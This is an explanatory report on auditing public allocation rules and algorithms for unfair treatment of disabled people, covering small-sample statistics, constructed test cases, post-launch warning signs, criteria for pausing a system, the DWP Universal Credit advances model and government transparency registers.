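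The audit also compared candidates with the city's labour force. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the labour force, but none appeared in the agency's records. Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell whether they never registered, the agency's searches excluded them, or someone had removed them from the data. Comparing the candidates only with each other would not have revealed the gap.

People who give up also disappear from waiting-time figures. Suppose 100 disabled people join a list, staff see 80 of them after ten weeks on average, and the other 20 give up after 30 weeks. The average wait is ten weeks for the people seen, but 14 weeks for everyone who joined. A rule can therefore appear to shorten waits by discouraging people. The service should ring some of the people who dropped out, and should estimate from surveys or benefit records how many eligible people never asked.

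England's hospitals can't yet make these comparisons from national figures. The Health Foundation has used those figures to compare waits by ethnicity and deprivation across specialties and areas, but the files described in NHS England's *Waiting List Minimum Data Set (WLMDS) Information* still have no breakdown by disability. Healthwatch Coventry's *Breaking down NHS waiting lists to tackle inequalities* (2025) describes research in which disabled people were among the groups that often faced longer waits.

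### Why the usual fairness statistics fit disability badly

Standard group-fairness statistics compare the share of each group that gets a service, or how often the rule makes mistakes about each group. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) explains why these comparisons are difficult for disability. Information about disability is sensitive and often missing, the groups may differ in ways that ought to affect the result, and an overall figure for disabled people can hide discrimination against some of them. If a phone-only booking line shuts out all 12 deaf patients among 400 disabled patients, the success rate for disabled patients can still be 97%.

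Splitting the group up leaves too few people in each part. The usual formula for the number needed in each of two equal groups is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A service needs about 430 people in each group to tell a 10% failure rate from a 5% one, and about 140 in each to tell 15% from 5%. If the comparison group has thousands of people, about 200 disabled people are enough to tell 10% from 5%, but few local services have 200 users with the same impairment. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) extends the method to other common fairness measures.

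Suppose a clinic sees 20 people with aphasia a year. If their true failure rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that the clinic records no failures, and if it is 10%, the chance is still 12%. Luck can also produce false alarms. With a true rate of 5%, three or more of the 20 will fail about one year in 13. A clinic that checks 15 groups of this size has roughly a two in three chance of finding at least one with three or more failures, even if the true rate is 5% in every group.

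Auditing is even harder for outsiders, because the public body may give them only totals or a sample of the data. *Access Denied* (2025) notes that limited data makes differences between groups harder to estimate.

### What to do when the numbers are small

Pooling data across clinics is the most direct remedy for small samples. If 22 clinics each have 20 patients in a group, together they have 440. Each clinic should still report its own counts, because a good average could hide one bad clinic. Pooling patients by access need also helps. People who need a 20-minute slot may have a dozen different diagnoses, but a shorter slot is inadequate for all of them for the same reason.

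A Bayesian estimate makes better use of data from small groups by combining it with what the service already knows. Suppose the overall failure rate is 5% and the clinic gives that rate the weight of 40 patients, two of whom failed. If four of 20 patients with aphasia then fail, the estimate is six failures in 60, or 10%, instead of the raw 20%. The clinic has to choose the weight, and a heavy one would delay the detection of a real problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses this approach for small groups and ordinary significance tests for large ones.

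Testers can check the rule with made-up cases, without a sample of real ones. They can enter a patient who needs a hoist and 20 minutes, and check that the booking includes both. They can then change one fact, such as how the patient communicates, and check that the patient's priority stays the same. A fixed rule that gets one case wrong will get every identical case wrong, so a single failure proves there is a fault. Some of the cases should come from disabled users, who know what has gone wrong before. They might suggest a patient whose carer arrives at 10, or a rider who needs to be dropped off at the side door.

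Staff can also review every failure in a small group one by one. Three missed appointments among 20 people are weak statistical evidence, but if all three patients are deaf and the clinic had left each of them a voicemail, the cause is obvious.

Patients can raise problems that no accuracy test would find. In the kidney study, the team discovered that patients and their families didn't understand how doctors would use the model, so it redesigned the model's screens.

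### Signs of trouble after launch

Bunching just above a cutoff can be a sign that some scores were raised to reach it. Suppose a care service gives a higher budget to people who score at least 60 points. If about 70 people usually fall in each two-point band, but 30 score 58 or 59 and 110 score 60 or 61, then about 40 people may have had their scores raised. The bunching may also have a harmless cause, such as most questions giving points in fives. Reassessing a random sample of people on each side of the cutoff would show which explanation is right.

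**Staff change answers to get the result they want.** The software should log the original answer and every edit made after the result appears. If 180 of 200 edits raise the score, some staff may be cheating, or the rule may be missing a need that staff can see. Where assessors can't override the result, as in Australia, they can help someone only by changing the answers.

Misreporting is more likely when money depends on the reports. One US programme gives states money to replace lead water pipes according to how many they report. *Don't look now* (2026) says that the federal environmental agency took back about $314 million from two states in 2026 after both had over-claimed. The paper proposes estimating need from random audits, and assuming that unreported pipes are lead at the rate the audits find instead of counting them as zero. A care service could likewise reassess a random sample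 of people and use the rate of need it finds to estimate need where answers are blank.

A high success rate for appeals suggests a fault, and the reasons for the successful appeals show where to look. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the system works, since people may not know they can appeal or may not understand the decision. The Australian Ombudsman found this problem with the aged care tool.

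If more people miss appointments and the rise is mostly among people with a recorded access need, the rule may be offering them slots they can't use, such as an 8.30 appointment for someone whose carer comes at nine.

### What should pause the system

A public body should write down its reasons for stopping before the launch, when nobody yet has a reputation to protect. They could include:

- the rule contributed to a death or serious injury
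- the software has dropped or ignored recorded access needs
- a constructed case that used to pass now fails
- a group that normally gets the service has had none of it for two weeks
- waits within an urgency class have differed by more than a set limit for two months running

One named person needs the authority to pause the rule on the day a fault is found. If the fault affects only one group, such as deaf patients, staff can book those patients by hand and keep the rule for everyone else, since the old method may be worse for them. This works only if the service has kept staff who know how to book by hand. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI tools in medicine, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change or retire them in routine use.

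### Recent audits that looked at disability

Very few published audits from 2025 and 2026 examine how a public allocation system treats disabled people. The Barcelona data had no field for disability. Health New Zealand assessed two waiting-list tools against the country's Algorithm Charter earlier, in March 2024. Its *Appendix 8* (2024) sets out a risk rating under which the charter's commitments range from optional for a low-risk tool to compulsory for a high-risk one.

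The most relevant audit covers a fraud-detection model run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model flags risky requests, and a member of staff then decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) analyses requests from April 2024 to March 2025. DWP tests a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered the question about it. Too few flagged claimants had answered the equality questions, so DWP couldn't test disability.

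DWP instead compared people who had reported an illness, disability or ongoing condition when they claimed with people who hadn't, and warned that this is no substitute for legal disability. The model flagged the first group 0.37 times as often as the second. Among the people flagged, staff refused the advance to the first group 0.55 times as often. DWP counted this as a good outcome because both ratios were below 1.

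That reading is too generous. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of every 10,000 people who report no illness, and staff refuse 200 of them an advance. On DWP's ratios, it would flag 370 of every 10,000 people who report an illness, and staff would refuse about 41. People who report an illness would then be less likely to face a needless check (3.3% against 8%), but flags on them would be wrong more often (89% of the time against 80%). The audit also counts a flag as correct whenever staff refuse the advance, so a claimant too ill to supply evidence in time would count as a correctly detected fraud.

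A wrong flag usually did little harm, because the median delay was one day. DWP decided to keep the model running but retrain it because of disparities by age and nationality. Its February 2024 analysis had also found significant disparities by disability, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Big Brother Watch found disparities by reported illness in documents on the live model and several pilot tools (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, checked the model only for nationality disparities and took no further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

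DWP did all the disability analysis itself, and auditors who are close to the work they check can miss or excuse its faults. For example, according to Disability News Service's *DWP forced to release report that includes ‘outrageous’ revelation* (2026), the auditors who checked the quality of disability benefit assessment reports were on secondment from the private companies that wrote them.

### What public registers disclose

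Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The register grew from 59 records in May 2025 (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) to 125 by the spring of 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). The guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), uses the fictional example of a tool that allocates children to secondary schools and takes special needs into account.

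Allocation rules for disabled people are hard to find in *Algorithmic transparency records*. In June 2026 its list of organisations included NHS England and the Department for Transport but no individual hospital trust or transport operator. The guidance encourages bodies outside central government to publish but does not require it, so a patient in Coventry or Barnsley has to rely on what the hospital chooses to say.

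DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* shows how much a record can leave out. It explains the model's purpose, the human review and the conditions for retraining, but gives no conditions for switching the model off. It states that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random checks. DWP withheld the model's design, its training data, how complete that data was and how often staff use the model. The record describes the inputs only as "claim characteristics", so a claimant can't tell whether reporting an illness affects the result.

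Secrecy is easier to defend for a fraud check, because fraudsters could use the details to avoid it. There is much less reason to keep a waiting-list score secret, and Barnsley publishes its points. Some patients might exaggerate their symptoms if they knew the weights, but the hospital can check most of the factors against its own records.

Other countries' registers have similar gaps. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 systems in Canada's federal register and found that 86% were for internal use. The entries described the technology but gave little information about staff discretion, training or how uncertain the results were. In Australia, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative a year after they became compulsory.

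The most useful record for an allocation rule would list the factors and their weights, the waiting times within each urgency class for people with and without access needs, the number of people whose needs nobody has asked about, and the results of appeals. A hospital that runs the checks described here will already have this information.
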